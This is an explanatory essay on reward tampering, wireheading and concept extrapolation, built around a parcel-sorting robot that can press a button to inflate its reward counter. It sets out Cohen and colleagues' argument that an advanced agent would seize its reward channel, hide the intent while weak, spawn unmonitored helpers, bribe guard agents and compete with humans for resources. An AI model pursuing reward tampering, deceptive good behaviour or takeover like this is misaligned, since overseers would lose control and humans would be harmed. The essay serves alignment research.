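# Reward signal or world state: which one concept extrapolation chooses once an agent can tamper with its reward

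## How a reward signal and its task come apart

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from scores instead of worked examples. The program, called the agent, observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many rounds, a training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes, so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Designers use this method when they can recognise a good result more easily than they can describe how to get one.

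A designer wants a clean house or a won game, but the reward the agent receives is a number from a sensor, a program or a human rater. As long as that number accurately reflects the task, the agent can score well only by doing the task. Once the agent can raise the number directly, getting a high number and finishing the task can conflict. The agent's training fits both goals equally well, so it doesn't show which one to pursue when they conflict. Concept extrapolation is a family of methods for carrying a goal into situations that training did not cover. Whether these methods would choose the task over the number is an open question.

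### A parcel robot and its counter

For example, a robot might sort parcels in a warehouse. A counter registers each parcel that lands in the right bin, and the robot receives the total as its reward at the end of the shift. The counter, its cable and the software that logs the total make up the reward channel, which carries the reward to the agent. The value that arrives is the reward signal. Throughout training the counter works perfectly, so the reward signal always equals the number of parcels sorted correctly.

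Then the firm moves the robot to a new station, where its arm can reach a test button on the side of the counter. A shift of sorting yields 8 sorted parcels and a count of 8, while pressing the button yields no sorted parcels and a count of 100. Pressing the button is a tampering option, an available action that changes the reward signal without doing the task the signal measures. Getting reward by taking control of the signal in this way is called wireheading.

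The usual picture of reinforcement learning does not allow for such a button. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard introduction, Sutton and Barto treat the computation of the reward as part of the agent's environment because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. That was true at the robot's old station. At the new one, the counter is still part of the environment, but the robot can now operate it.

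*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the intended reward, which encourages the task, from the observed reward, which is whatever reaches the agent. It defines reward tampering as inappropriate influence by the agent on the process that produces the observed reward. An agent can tamper with different parts of this process. Pressing the test button feeds the process false information about the world, whereas a robot that rewrote the software for converting counts into rewards would change the reward function itself. The paper's examples of a changed reward function include a real one from 1954, in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed the button that stimulated it and forgot to eat and sleep.

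Tampering is narrower than reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a survey, uses the broader term for any effective but unintended way of obtaining reward, whether through a flawed scoring rule or a bug in the environment, and describes the border between those two as fuzzy. Suppose the robot sorts only light envelopes and leaves the heavy boxes on the belt. It has exploited a poor scoring rule, but the count is accurate, and a rule that gave points by weight might fix the problem. If the robot presses the button instead, the count no longer depends on the parcels, so no rule that uses the count will help.

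### Two goals that fit the same record

Write s for the state of the warehouse at the end of a shift, n(s) for the number of parcels sorted and c(s) for the number on the counter. The signal reading is the hypothesis that the goal is a high reward signal, however the robot produces it. The world-state reading is the hypothesis that the goal is the state of the world behind the signal, here sorted parcels. As reward functions:

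R_signal(s) = c(s)

R_world(s) = n(s)

| Shift | R_world: parcels sorted | R_signal: count |
|---|---|---|
| Training, slow shift | 3 | 3 |
| Training, good shift | 8 | 8 |
| New station, robot sorts | 8 | 8 |
| New station, robot presses the button | 0 | 100 |

R_signal and R_world agree on every state in which nobody has pressed the button, and training contains only such states. At the new station, they rank pressing and sorting in opposite orders. R_signal assigns 100 to pressing and 8 to sorting, while R_world assigns 0 to pressing and 8 to sorting.

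More training of the same kind cannot distinguish the two readings. A learner that uses Bayes' rule starts with prior odds and multiplies them, at each observation, by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. After a shift with 8 parcels and a count of 8, the ratio is 1, because both functions predicted a reward of 8. A learner that begins at 19 to 1 in favour of the world-state reading will therefore still be at 19 to 1 after ten million such shifts. The data alone cannot distinguish the readings for a neural network either, since a network that computes R_signal and one that computes R_world make the same errors on the training set. Anything that favours one reading must come from elsewhere, perhaps from a built-in bias towards simpler hypotheses or from observations of a new kind.

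New observations of the reward may not help either. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, models a world in which every state has a true reward and a corruption function may alter that reward before the agent sees it. In one example, a house robot gets full reward by standing in the shower, where water short-circuits its sensor. The robot might suspect the shower and bake cakes instead, but it can't tell whether the cake reward is the corrupt one. The paper's No Free Lunch theorem measures a policy by its worst-case regret, the most true reward it can lose compared with an agent that knows which world it is in. If any true reward function can occur with any corruption function, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the maximum possible. This assumption is extreme because it removes every link between the observed reward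 and the true one, but the theorem shows that some limit on how the channel can fail must come from outside the reward data. The parcel robot can press the button, see 100, and still not know whether the press was worth 100 or was worth 0 and misreported by the channel.

### Three questions about one button

Arguments about wireheading often conflate three questions: which hypothesis predicts the future reward signal, which goal the signal was evidence for, and which goal the trained system actually pursues.

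The signal reading predicts reward better than the world-state reading. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes two models of reward that explain an agent's past equally well. In the distal model, reward depends on what the sensor points at, and in the proximal model, it depends on what the sensor receives. His own example is a magic box that displays how good the world is, with a camera aimed at it. An experiment on the channel can distinguish the models. If the robot presses the button, the distal model predicts a reward of 0 and the proximal model predicts 100. The robot presses it and receives 100, so the distal model is false as a predictor of reward. Any agent that must forecast its own rewards therefore has to account for the button.

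It doesn't follow that the firm installed the counter to encourage button-pressing. Someone who holds a match under a thermometer expects a high reading but doesn't conclude that the room has warmed up. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) builds this difference into an agent by giving it two sets of beliefs, B and C. B covers the rewards the agent expects to observe in each state. C covers the possible utility functions, which are the candidates for what the reward has been measuring. When the reward channel is accurate, B and C assign every reward the same probability, but after a button press they differ. If the parcel robot gives odds of 19 to 1 for the world-state reading, B assigns a count of 100 a probability of 1, while C assigns it 0.05, the weight the robot gives to the signal reading.

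Separate beliefs about the goal are not enough to stop the robot from pressing the button. Suppose it evaluates a press by predicting the count it will see, updating its beliefs about the goal on that count, and scoring the outcome with the updated beliefs. If it takes the count at face value, a count of 100 with no parcels sorted rules out R_world, so R_signal gets full weight and the press scores 100, against 8 for sorting. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without a further constraint, any agent that uses reward as evidence in this way gives each action the same value that an ordinary reward maximiser would. If the robot had used its earlier beliefs instead, the press would have scored 0.05 × 100 = 5, and the robot would have sorted the parcels. Its mistake is to treat a count that it set itself as evidence about its goal. Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to restrict the actions the agent may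 choose.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent that receives a large reward may decide that sending the reward was itself what satisfied its designers, and that "no observation can refute that". This seems right, but once the agent allows that a channel can misreport, a count of 100 from a pressed button doesn't refute the hypothesis that the task was about parcels either. Observation alone can't decide between the two hypotheses, so an argument that the agent will choose the reward signal needs further premises.

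What the trained system pursues is a separate factual question, and the system may not weigh hypotheses at all. During training, the reward goes into the algorithm that adjusts the policy. The policy itself may or may not contain anything that refers to reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* sets out several rival predictions about powerful AI: that it will pursue reward for its own sake, that reward will have trained a mix of context-dependent patterns into it, or that it will have some almost arbitrary long-term goal. These predictions share a justification, since any such system would behave in ways that training rewards highly. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, says it matters which prediction is true because nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending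 on the motivation behind it.

*Reward Function Design* explains that planning agents generally judge a complex plan by a learned value function, which is trained to approximate the reward. Its estimates can differ from the reward in unfamiliar situations. A robot whose value function was trained only on honest counts could rate the button at 100, 0 or anything else. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) treats valuing explicit rewards, rather than the states and actions they correspond to, as a misgeneralisation that would give an agent an incentive to modify its own goal.

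An agent's behaviour can be a poor guide to whether it is pursuing its reward signal or the task. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports an experiment on DoorKey, a small gridworld in which an agent must fetch a key and open a door. The agents learned with the help of an intrinsic reward, which their own software generates and which an automated search had found. Their mean score for learning the task was 0.829. When the experimenters added a free action that reset the reward, the score fell to 0.136, below the 0.286 of agents trained on the task reward alone. Yet in the last tenth of training the agents used the reset on only 7.9% of steps, where choosing actions at random would give 14.3%. This low rate doesn't settle what they were pursuing, because a reset may yield reward only occasionally. Still, a signal can evidently stop teaching the task even when the agent isn't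 visibly pursuing the signal.

### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

Concept extrapolation addresses the question about evidence, one of the three questions above. It starts from model splintering, in which the features used to define a goal break down when the agent's model of the world changes. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines concept extrapolation as the ability to take a concept, feature or goal from the context in which it was defined and extend it safely to a more general context. The agent first generates candidate extensions of the goal that fit all the training data, then chooses among them or combines them.

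Stuart Armstrong, the researcher most closely associated with the idea, describes a case similar to the parcel robot's in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview. An AI gets its reward from images labeled "happy" or "sad". In the original images, every smiling face has the word "happy" written across it and every unsmiling face has the word "sad", so the AI has no need to distinguish expression from text. Then it gains the ability to change the text. Expression and text become two separate features, and the old goal does not cover an unsmiling face with "happy" written on it. The parcel robot's goal splinters in the same way when the robot becomes able to reach the button. Much the same happens if the robot only learns that the button had been there all along. In either case, its model of the world now includes states in which the count doesn't match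 the parcels, and its training never determined how to value those states.

This assumes the agent treats its goal as a revisable hypothesis, and many agents don't. An ordinary reward maximiser has nothing to extrapolate. Its objective is the sum of the rewards it receives, that definition still applies at the new station, and pressing the button is simply a better action than any it had before. A robot with R_world written into its code has nothing to extrapolate either, because its code already specifies the intended goal. A system whose goal formed in its weights during training may have no step for detecting that the goal has become ambiguous. Armstrong has in mind agents with a process for extending their values as their environment changes. In retrospect, that process should be compatible with the behaviour of a Bayesian learner that had been gathering information about its goal.

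Such a robot, if it managed to generate both R_signal and R_world, would still need a rule for acting on them at the new station. A plain weighted average is risky. Sorting is worth 8 on either reading, while pressing the button is worth 100 times the weight on the signal reading, so the robot presses it as soon as that weight passes 8 percent.

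## The case that the agent will settle on the signal

The parcel robot can revise its initial odds by pressing the button once and seeing what reward arrives. Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would run an experiment like this, find that reward follows the channel, and then try to gain permanent control of the channel. Their argument rests on six assumptions, and Cohen names cases in which four of them fail.

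### A perfect measure and a camera

This argument assumes a perfect measure, unlike the many warnings about AI that start from a badly chosen reward. Cohen's magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that is always right about how good the world is compared with how good it could be. A camera films the box, and a program reads the digits in the image and passes the number to the agent as its reward. The agent must learn for itself how its actions change the number, because nobody has a program for the real world that it could work from, as a chess program can work from the rules of chess.

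The distal model ties reward to the number on the box, and the proximal model ties it to the number the camera sees. Other models tie reward to other points in the same chain, such as the number sent down the wire from the digit-reading program. In the parcel warehouse, the sorted parcels correspond to the box and the counter corresponds to the camera.

In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen says he dislikes the common term "specification gaming" for this problem because it suggests that a more careful designer could have specified the reward correctly. The designers in his example did have a correct measure, but the agent can still interfere with it because any reward has to reach the agent through some physical process.

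### The six assumptions

Cohen and his co-authors number their assumptions as follows. The illustrations and exceptions come from his interview with Hear This Idea.

1. A sufficiently advanced agent generates hypotheses about its environment, including where its reward comes from, at least as well as a human. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to guess early what a game rewards, check the guess, and use the remaining plays to exploit it. Some critics doubt that trained agents aim at reward at all, to which Cohen replies that an agent could hardly outdo every human at getting reward without trying.
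2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what information is worth. Cohen has designed an agent that violates this assumption, so he doesn't regard it as a certainty. He expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.
3. The agent has no large inductive bias towards the distal model, meaning no strong preference for it before seeing any data. Cohen thinks a chess program would have such a bias.
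4. An experiment that separates the two models costs little. This fails for a sufficiently short-sighted agent, because an experiment takes up more of the time it cares about.
5. If no theoretical argument rules an achievement out, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it. The achievement in question is lasting control over its own reward. An agent whose actions can't reach beyond a sealed room might be an exception.
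6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at a game if winning is possible. The weaker players here are the people who would want to stop it. Cohen offers no exception.

The first four assumptions are enough for the agent to run the experiment and adopt the proximal model. The last two determine how far it can go afterwards. According to *Michael Cohen*, a short profile on the site of the AI safety organisation LawZero, Cohen's research mostly aims to find agents that violate the assumptions, and it has had some success.

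In the interview, Cohen describes a pessimistic learner, which keeps a range of models that still predict its past fairly well and scores each plan by the worst result that any of them predicts. For the parcel robot, the worst predicted result of pressing the button is 0, from the distal model, while sorting is worth 8 on either model. A pessimistic robot would therefore sort parcels on every shift and never find out which model was right. It does this by giving up a possible gain that a rational planner would investigate.

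### What one press is worth

Bayesian learners often start out favoring simpler hypotheses, with each extra bit in a hypothesis's shortest description halving its prior probability. Suppose the proximal model takes 10 more bits to describe than the distal model. The prior odds of the proximal model are then 1 to 1,024, a probability of 1 in 1,025. Ordinary shifts leave these odds unchanged because both likelihoods are 1.

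If the robot spends a shift on the button and the distal model is right, it loses the 8 it would have earned from sorting. If the proximal model is right, it receives 100 instead of 8, and it can repeat the trick on every later shift. Over 1,000 shifts, including the one with the test, the sums are:

Expected gain = 92 × 1,000 / 1,025 ≈ 90

Expected loss = 8 × 1,024 / 1,025 ≈ 8

The robot presses the button, even though it is 99.9 percent confident that the press will earn nothing. In general, if the proximal model needs k extra bits and the robot plans over N shifts, it presses when 2^k is less than 92N/8. For 1,000 shifts, it presses when k is below about 13.5.

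| Extra bits for the proximal model | Its probability | Expected gain from a press | Does the robot press? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 46,000 | Yes |
| 10 | 1 in 1,025 | 90 | Yes |
| 13 | 1 in 8,193 | 11 | Yes |
| 14 | 1 in 16,385 | 6 | No |
| 40 | about 1 in 1.1 trillion | less than 0.000001 | No |

These numbers are illustrative. A longer horizon makes the test more attractive, but each extra bit doubles the number of shifts needed to justify it. At 10 bits, the robot runs the test if it plans over at least 90 shifts, while at 40 bits it would have to plan over about 96 billion.

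The robot could also test the models while losing less work, by sorting parcels all day and pressing the button in the last second of the shift. If the button sets the counter to 100 whatever it showed before, the distal model predicts a reward of 8 and the proximal model predicts 100. If the test loses only one hundredth of a parcel of work, the threshold rises to about 23 bits. Cohen defends the fourth assumption by arguing that a brilliant agent can usually think of an experiment that sacrifices little reward.

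However, no experiment will work if the agent stops receiving reward. Developers often train a system with rewards and then deploy it without them. In that case, pressing the button would teach the robot nothing about what its reward depends on. Cohen acknowledges in the interview that some agents never see reward after training. He expects them to be of limited use in some settings, because an agent that can't check its guesses can't learn on the job what it should be doing.

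### From one press to control of the channel

With the magic box, the agent could run the test by writing a number on a piece of paper and sliding it between the box and the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the distal model has failed to predict it. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a summary for general readers in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter write that the agent then turns to maximising the number its camera sees. It can always do more to make a 1 more certain, because asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans could all damage the camera, and more energy can always reduce the risk.

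In his Hear This Idea interview, Cohen gives a numerical example. An agent that can use more energy to raise its chance of maximum reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷ will do so, because nothing in its objective discourages using it. People need some of that energy to grow food, so the argument about the camera leads to a conflict over resources, which Cohen and his co-authors expect humans to lose.

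A cruder plan, such as leaving the paper in front of the camera, would score badly because people would notice and switch the agent off, and it would lose all its later reward. Editing the memory cell that stores the reward has the same weakness unless the agent also protects the computer. For this reason, Cohen doubts that an agent too weak to take over would cause a smaller version of the same disaster. So good behaviour from a weaker agent is poor evidence against the argument, since the agent would have reason to behave even if it had already adopted the proximal model.

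Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* quotes a crude example from *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* of how an agent might start tampering with its reward. An agent with only an internet connection sets up unmonitored helper programs. One of them buys, steals or builds a robot, which replaces the human operator and enters high rewards. Using other advanced agents as guards might not prevent this. Cohen points out that if the guards also want reward, the first agent can offer them maximum reward forever in exchange for staying out of the way.

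### The chess player and the prior

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the agent has no strong bias towards the distal model, as Cohen's own counterexample shows. A chess program's actions are moves on a board. Its distal model is that it gets reward for winning. Its proximal model is that a computer on a planet is simulating a game of chess, and that reward arrives when the computer evaluates the game as a win. The proximal model has to describe the game and a good deal of physics and engineering, which would surely take far more than 40 extra bits. The program would also struggle to design an experiment from chess moves to tell the two models apart. A rational planner in this position would spend no time on the question and would just play chess.

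If a general-purpose agent's work already requires it to understand cameras, computers and the people who run them, its model of the world contains every part that the proximal model needs. It only has to link reward to the camera instead of the box, which might take very few bits. The knowledge that makes an agent useful outside a game therefore tends to remove the bias that kept the chess program from settling on the reward signal.

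A strong bias also keeps the agent from running the test, but the agent can still learn the answer by accident. Suppose the parcel robot starts 40 bits against the proximal model, and a worker unintentionally leans on the button during a shift in which no parcels arrive. The distal model might give a reward of 100 in such a shift a one-in-a-million chance, while the proximal model predicts it with certainty. This multiplies the odds in favor of the proximal model by a million, or about 20 bits. The robot still wouldn't give up a full shift to test the button, but it would now press it in the last second of one.

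Designers might try to build the bias in, either with a button that marks some rewards as not counting or through the prior itself. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) uses the prior, in a theoretical agent called BoMAI that would need far too much computation to run. BoMAI is sealed in a room with a human operator, who reads its messages, types replies and enters rewards. It maximizes only the current episode's reward, and opening the door ends the episode. Its actions can therefore affect the outside world only after all the rewards it is maximizing have been given.

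BoMAI has to learn that its reward is what the operator enters. It might instead model reward as whatever value the computer has stored. It could then try to trick the operator into starting some process outside the room that would later change that value. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, the two models are equally accurate. BoMAI plans with the single most probable model, so its prior has to determine which of the two it uses.

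The prior gives each model a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells the model can use to work out what happens during an episode, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. A model in which outside events affect the current reward has to keep track of the outside world as well as the room, so it should need more cells. If it needs 10 more, its relative weight falls by 10 bits (a factor of 2^10) when β is 1/2, and by 40 bits (a factor of 2^40) when β is 1/16. The designer can therefore strengthen the bias by lowering β, without knowing exactly what the dangerous models look like.

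The paper's safety theorem concerns "benign" models, in which an episode's reward doesn't depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in that episode. As β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true model (the Space Requirements Assumption).

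Their Appendix D offers some evidence for a looser version of this assumption, that larger environments take more memory to model. It uses ten environments from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard reinforcement learning tasks with a public leaderboard. For each environment, Cohen and colleagues took the above-median agent with the smallest neural network, measured by its widest hidden layer, and compared that width with the number of variables in the environment's state. The widths run from 8 to 24 units for environments with two to four variables, and are 400 and 1,600 units for the two with 24 variables.

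The trend is real but is little evidence about the assumption. Network width differs fourfold between two environments of the same size, so something besides size affects it. Leaderboard entrants also choose widths for convenience, and a wide network doesn't prove that a narrower one would fail. The theorem needs a comparison between modelling a room and modelling the same room plus the world around it. The authors propose such a test as the next step and write that they "certainly do not claim to settle the matter".

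Even if the assumption holds, the prior doesn't make BoMAI pursue the task. The BoMAI paper acknowledges that the agent has an incentive to give the operator a convincing answer, which will be correct only as far as the operator can tell correct answers from merely convincing ones. A benign model can still treat the operator's approval as the source of reward. In the parcel warehouse, a penalty on memory might even favour the wrong model, because a counter takes less memory to track than a floor full of parcels. The penalty works for BoMAI because its designers arranged the room so that the dangerous models would need more memory.

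### What a press can settle about the goal

So far, the agent has been trying to predict and maximize reward. The experiment is decisive for such an agent, but it may be much less informative for an agent that treats reward as evidence about some further goal.

Suppose the robot knows that the button sets the counter to 100, and it gives the signal reading a probability of 1 in 1,025. Pressing the button refutes the world-state reading only if the robot assumes that the counter is always accurate.

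The robot may be unsure whether the counter can misreport. Suppose half the weight on the world-state reading is on versions in which the counter can misreport. Pressing the button rules out the other half, and the probability of the signal reading rises to 1 in 513. Further presses change nothing, because all the remaining hypotheses predict their result. A count of 100 from the button is then worth about 0.2 to the robot, against 8 for a shift of sorting, provided that it doesn't treat a count it set itself as proof of success. It has learned that the count can differ from the number of parcels sorted, and it goes back to sorting.

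Cohen intends his argument to cover such agents too. In the Hear This Idea interview, he defines reward as any observation that the agent's algorithm treats as evidence about its goal. A chatbot that learns what its user wants from remarks such as "perfect, that's great" could try to control what its microphone picks up. The paper extends the argument to approximate solutions of assistance games, in which an agent serves a person whose preferences it has to infer. In all these cases, the evidence reaches the agent through a physical channel that a capable agent could interfere with.

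He is right that further evidence can't rule out the signal reading. If the firm tells the robot that button presses don't count, the robot can suppose that its goal is to receive counts that nobody has rejected. Every correction is another message, and some version of the signal reading will fit it. But a hypothesis's weight depends on its prior as well as its fit to the data, and each added exception makes this one longer to describe.

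The two published versions of the paper's abstract differ on how far the argument goes. In both, Cohen and colleagues claim that no observation can refute the signal reading. In the version on the journal's site, they write that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent" and may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied its designers. In the version in the British Library's catalogue, they make the result conditional on "a few assumptions" and say only that the agent may hypothesize this about its designers. They then argue that the ambiguity will lead it to intervene.

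The more cautious wording fits the argument better. An agent that can't rule out the signal reading has reason to keep it as a hypothesis. To conclude that the signal was the goal all along, it would also need a prior that favours that reading, or a world-state reading so rigid that one false count refutes it.

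## The case that the goal can be extended to the state of the world

Armstrong grants that the signal reading fits the training data and that more data of the same kind won't rule it out. But he argues that the world-state reading is close enough behind for an agent that looks for alternatives to find it. Franklin and colleagues, including Armstrong, go further and claim that AI alignment, making AI systems pursue what people intend, can't succeed without concept extrapolation. The argument starts from a formal description of what happens to a goal when an agent's model of the world changes.

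### Models, refinements and goals

Armstrong describes a model as M = {F, E, Q}. F is the set of features the model uses, such as the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas. E is the set of environments, the combinations of feature values for which the model works. Q is a probability distribution that connects the features, so an agent that knows some of them can infer something about the others. For an ideal gas, Q is the law that determines the temperature from the other three features. Armstrong wants to study how an agent gets from one imperfect model to the next, so the description leaves out the true state of the universe.

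A refinement replaces M with a model M* = {F*, E*, Q*} that covers at least the same environments and predicts them at least as well. A map q takes new environments back to old ones. Every old environment has at least one new counterpart and may have many. The van der Waals equations refine the ideal gas law by adding a feature for the volume that the molecules take up. A litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen are the same environment in the old model but different environments in the new one, and q maps both to that one old environment. Some new environments may have no old counterpart, so q is defined only on a subset of E*, which Armstrong calls E*₀.

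Suppose the agent had a reward function R on the old model. A reward function R* on the new model is a refactoring of R if, for every environment e* in E*₀,

R*(e*) = R(q(e*))

R* must agree with R on E*₀, where R applies. Outside E*₀ it can assign any value, so Armstrong also asks for a "natural" refactoring, roughly a simple one. If exactly one natural refactoring exists, the reward function carries over to the new model. Otherwise the refinement has splintered it.

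### The count and the parcels

At its old station, the parcel robot needed only one feature k, the number for the shift, and the reward function R(k) = k, because it didn't have to distinguish the count from the parcels. At the new station it needs two features, c for the count and n for the parcels sorted. E*₀ consists of the environments where c and n are equal, and q maps (8, 8) back to 8. Pressing the button gives (100, 0), which has no counterpart at the old station.

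All of these functions satisfy Armstrong's condition:

| Candidate reward function | Sorting: c = 8, n = 8 | Pressing: c = 100, n = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| c | 8 | 100 |
| n | 8 | 0 |
| Average of c and n | 8 | 50 |
| Smaller of c and n | 8 | 0 |
| n, minus 1,000 if c and n differ | 8 | −1,000 |

Several of them are simple and they disagree about the button, so the reward function has splintered.

A new feature doesn't always have this effect. If the robot learns that every sorted parcel swings a flap at the mouth of the bin, it could count either swings or parcels. But if only parcels ever move the flap, the two counts agree in every environment the robot could meet, so it makes no difference which one the robot uses.

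The order in which the robot learns things can hide a splintering. Suppose the count is its only feature when it arrives at the new station and sees the count jump to 100. The goal "a high count" carries over easily, because the model contains nothing else the goal could be about. When the robot later learns to represent parcels, "a high count" carries over again, but now it is plainly a goal about the counter. The goal didn't splinter at either step, though comparing the training shifts directly with the final model would have turned up both readings. An agent that only extended the latest version of its goal could therefore end up with the signal reading without ever choosing between the two, so Armstrong's rule is to go back to the training environment each time.

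The formalism is better at detecting the problem than at solving it, because nearly everything depends on which functions count as simple. In his AXRP interview, Armstrong says that it is general enough to produce toy examples in which extrapolation succeeds and others in which it fails, and that he doesn't know whether it is useful except as a tool for thinking. His slides on a version in category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them, list further weaknesses: features fit poorly into it, it has no place for improvements to Q, and it doesn't make transitions between models easy to understand, although that was its purpose.

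### Videos of happy people

Armstrong's main reason for optimism is an example from the same interview. Developers train an AI on videos of happy people, perhaps with videos of sad people as low-reward examples. The standard fear is that the AI, once powerful, will fill the universe with videos of happy people. Armstrong concedes that the wireheaded hypothesis is always the best explanation of the training data because it fits perfectly. But he ranks not far below it the hypothesis that there are actual humans in the world whose reactions and hormones differ when they are happy and when they are sad. An AI with a good model of the world already represents people, so this hypothesis requires little that is new. It would be far harder to fit the same data to stock prices or the moons of Jupiter.

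We can roughly quantify "not far below". Suppose that 1 video in 100 shows someone who looks happy but is miserable, or the reverse, and that the labels match how the person looks. The table gives the number of bits each hypothesis needs to account for the labels, excluding the bits needed to state the hypothesis.

| What the goal is about | 1,000 videos | 10,000 videos |
|---|---|---|
| How people look on film | 0 | 0 |
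| How people feel | about 81 | about 808 |
| The moons of Jupiter | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The hypotheses rank in the order Armstrong expects, and feelings do far better than moons. But each bit halves a hypothesis's weight, so a learner that judged by fit alone would give the hypothesis about feelings almost no weight after 1,000 videos, and less after 10,000. The ranking helps only an agent that can set the top hypothesis aside and move to the next. Armstrong thinks the wireheaded solution is relatively easy to rule out, at least if the world doesn't change too much. The parcel robot is in a better position because its counter never erred in training, so both readings fit its data perfectly and only their simplicity distinguishes them.

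In Cohen's argument, knowledge of the world makes the proximal model simple to state. The same knowledge makes hypotheses about people and parcels simple to state, so the two arguments are compatible on this point.

The weakest part of the ranking is the set of hypotheses between the top one and the intended one. The goal might be smiling faces, whether or not anyone films them, or people who act happy. Either could fit the labels better than real happiness does. An agent that discarded the hypothesis about videos might next pursue a world of people with fixed smiles. Armstrong expects many candidates in practice, but he thinks the simplest will fall into two rough groups, one about the video feed and the other about the humans it recorded. He may be right, but a goal in the second group can still be a bad one. A parcel robot with the goal "parcels passing the mouth of the bin" has a goal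 about the world, but could satisfy it by waving one parcel back and forth all day.

### What a proof or a test would need

Armstrong calls the ranking a strong belief and adds, "I have not proven this result." He would like both theory and experiments on it.

A proof would have to fix a language for stating hypotheses, because simplicity depends on the language. A hypothesis about people is very long in a language whose basic terms are pixels, but short in one whose basic terms include people. The proof would have to cover a broad class of world models and show that some acceptable hypothesis about the world always scores within a known distance of the wireheaded one. It would also have to show that no dangerous hypothesis scores better than the acceptable one, apart from those the agent can recognise and discard. This second result looks much harder, and it relies on a notion of "acceptable"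 that nobody can define formally. *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong's 2026 restatement of his position, warns against too much attachment to mathematical rigour. A proof relates formal objects to one another and is useful only if those objects correspond to things in the world.

In *Immobile AI makes a move*, Armstrong (2021) proposed an experiment in which an agent in a simulated 3D world can't move or turn its head, but can pick up nearby objects with a laser. It earns reward whenever it puts a black cube in the lower right corner of its field of view, where a second agent collects the cube. The first agent is one link in a chain of agents carrying cubes across the map. The experimenters then let the first agent walk around and explore, without giving it any more information about its reward.

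The agent could extend its goal in two obvious ways. It could go back to its old position, look straight ahead and carry on as before, which Armstrong calls ultra-conservative. It could also wirehead, for example by turning its head so that a cube drifts down and to the right across its view. The experiment is mainly meant to test whether the agent generates useful reward functions as well as the wireheaded ones, perhaps with a bonus for candidates that differ from each other. It is also meant to show what the agent would need to select the right reward function.

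The chain's purpose is to get the cubes across the map, but neither obvious extension is that goal. An agent that has seen only its own part of the floor may have no feature for the chain, and it can't propose a goal about something missing from its model. The happy-videos argument avoids this difficulty by assuming a good world model. To test the ranking itself, the experimenters would also have to score every candidate for fit and simplicity, count the harmful ones that outscore the intended goal, and repeat this with agents that know more or less about their surroundings.

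In the comments on the proposal, Rohin Shah pointed to a similar method, Inverse Reward Design, which treats the reward function a designer wrote as evidence about the one the designer wanted. At least one project had tried to scale it up and found it hard to get working. Adam Gleave replied that the method should do well on Armstrong's problem because it keeps an explicit distribution over possible reward functions, as other Bayesian methods do. Such a distribution preserves the alternatives, but someone still has to ensure that it includes the right reward function.

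### Getting the right candidate

This is why Armstrong puts most of his early effort into generating candidate goals. In the AXRP interview, he says that if an AI is hesitating between videos of happy humans and actual happy humans, most of the problem is solved, because people could tell it which one they meant or it could act cautiously on both. Most machine learning never reaches that point. A standard training run produces one candidate, and an ensemble, which trains several models on the same data, produces a few. Bayesian methods produce a huge number, but only from a prior their designers have supplied, which Armstrong considers a bit of a cheat.

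A missing candidate is a serious problem for the parcel robot. If the robot has both R_signal and R_world as candidates, one reliable yes-or-no answer is enough to distinguish them. But if it has only variants of R_signal, it can at best choose one of those, however many answers it gets.

"Most of the battle" may still be too optimistic for very capable systems. A sympathetic reader of Armstrong's posts was hopeful about generating several hypotheses and detecting when they conflict, but much less sure about what to do next. With an image classifier, the developers can print some pictures and ask which kind was meant. An advanced system might find that two inscrutable concepts in its model had diverged, and no picture would explain the difference to a person. The system could work out how to put the question itself, but its goals would already have to include finding out what people meant,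 so the question would no longer be an independent safeguard on those goals.

### The chief executive and the stock ticker

One of Armstrong's own examples seems to support the other side. In an online discussion of how people's values survive changes in their understanding, he described an AI chief executive whose reward comes from a stock ticker. While it is weak, it raises the value of the company. Once it is powerful enough, it takes over the ticker, which Armstrong called a correct extrapolation of its reward function. The executive's goal hasn't changed, but it can now raise the ticker without raising the company's value.

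Yet *Beyond the human training distribution*, which also features an AI chief executive, classes hacking the ticker as a degenerate solution. It notes that humans rarely decide that such a hack is the moral thing to do.

Both statements can be true, because a goal can have more than one correct extension. A high ticker and a valuable company both agree with the old reward function in every case it covered. Armstrong's example of temperature in the AXRP interview has the same structure. The everyday idea of hot and cold has two correct extensions, one in physics, as the derivative of energy with respect to entropy, and one in the study of how heat feels.

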